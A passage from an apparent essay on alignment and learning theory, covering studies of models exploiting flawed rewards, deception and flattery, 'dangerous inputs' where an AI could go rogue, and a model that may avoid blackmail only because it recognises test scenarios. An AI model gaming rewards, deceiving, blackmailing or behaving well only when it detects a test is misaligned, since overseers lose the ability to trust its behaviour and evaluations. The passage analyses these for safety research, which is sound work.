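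Kutasov and colleagues don't claim to have solved the problem. Their tests cover a finite set of situations, and they don't expect their methods to stop a model from exploiting flawed rewards if its training encourages it to. Lindsey is more pessimistic, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true, because Kutasov and colleagues reported the methods that generalised best out of many they had tried.

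Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But public benchmarks already existed for all ten problems, and nobody can use this approach on a failure that they don't yet know how to measure.

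The hardest cases to test are situations in which an AI could really succeed in going rogue, which Carlsmith (2025) calls "dangerous inputs" in *Giving AIs safe motivations*. They resemble traps because developers can't let a model fail in one and then correct it, so its good behaviour there has to generalise from situations in which failure was harmless.

### What the theorems imply for language models

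The finitary theorem applies to learners that have only samples. A language model also has its training text, which may include, for example, a warning against deleting backups. The theorem therefore doesn't show that written principles must fail. It implies that if a model is reliable about events too rare to occur in its trials, it must have drawn on knowledge from outside those trials.

The positive theorems are of little use here, even where they apply. With a length limit and a fixed grader, "no harm in this conversation" is PAC-learnable. But the bounds treat each history as a separate state, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. Language models can handle new conversations because they treat similar ones alike, which the bounds don't take into account.

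The lever environments are only an analogy for poor generalisation. The learner in them fails because the decisive event is rare, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in situations that differed from its training but need not be rare. In both cases, the data fit more than one explanation. A model that never blackmails in the test may have good values, or it may have learned to recognise that kind of story. The lever proof gives the number of samples needed to tell two environments apart, but nobody has a comparable formula for these two kinds of model.

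Results that make no assumption about how the agent learns carry over. These include the loss of up to 2η from a grader's errors and the 2,995 harmless test runs. Testing equal treatment by pairing runs also works for any agent that can be restarted.

In the discussion of *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, one participant claims that deep reinforcement learning must also have vanishing Bayesian regret for some natural prior, and that researchers don't yet know how to describe this prior or the rate of convergence. That may be true, but a designer needs to know both the prior and the rate to calculate how much training is enough, and would also have to check whether the prior contains traps.
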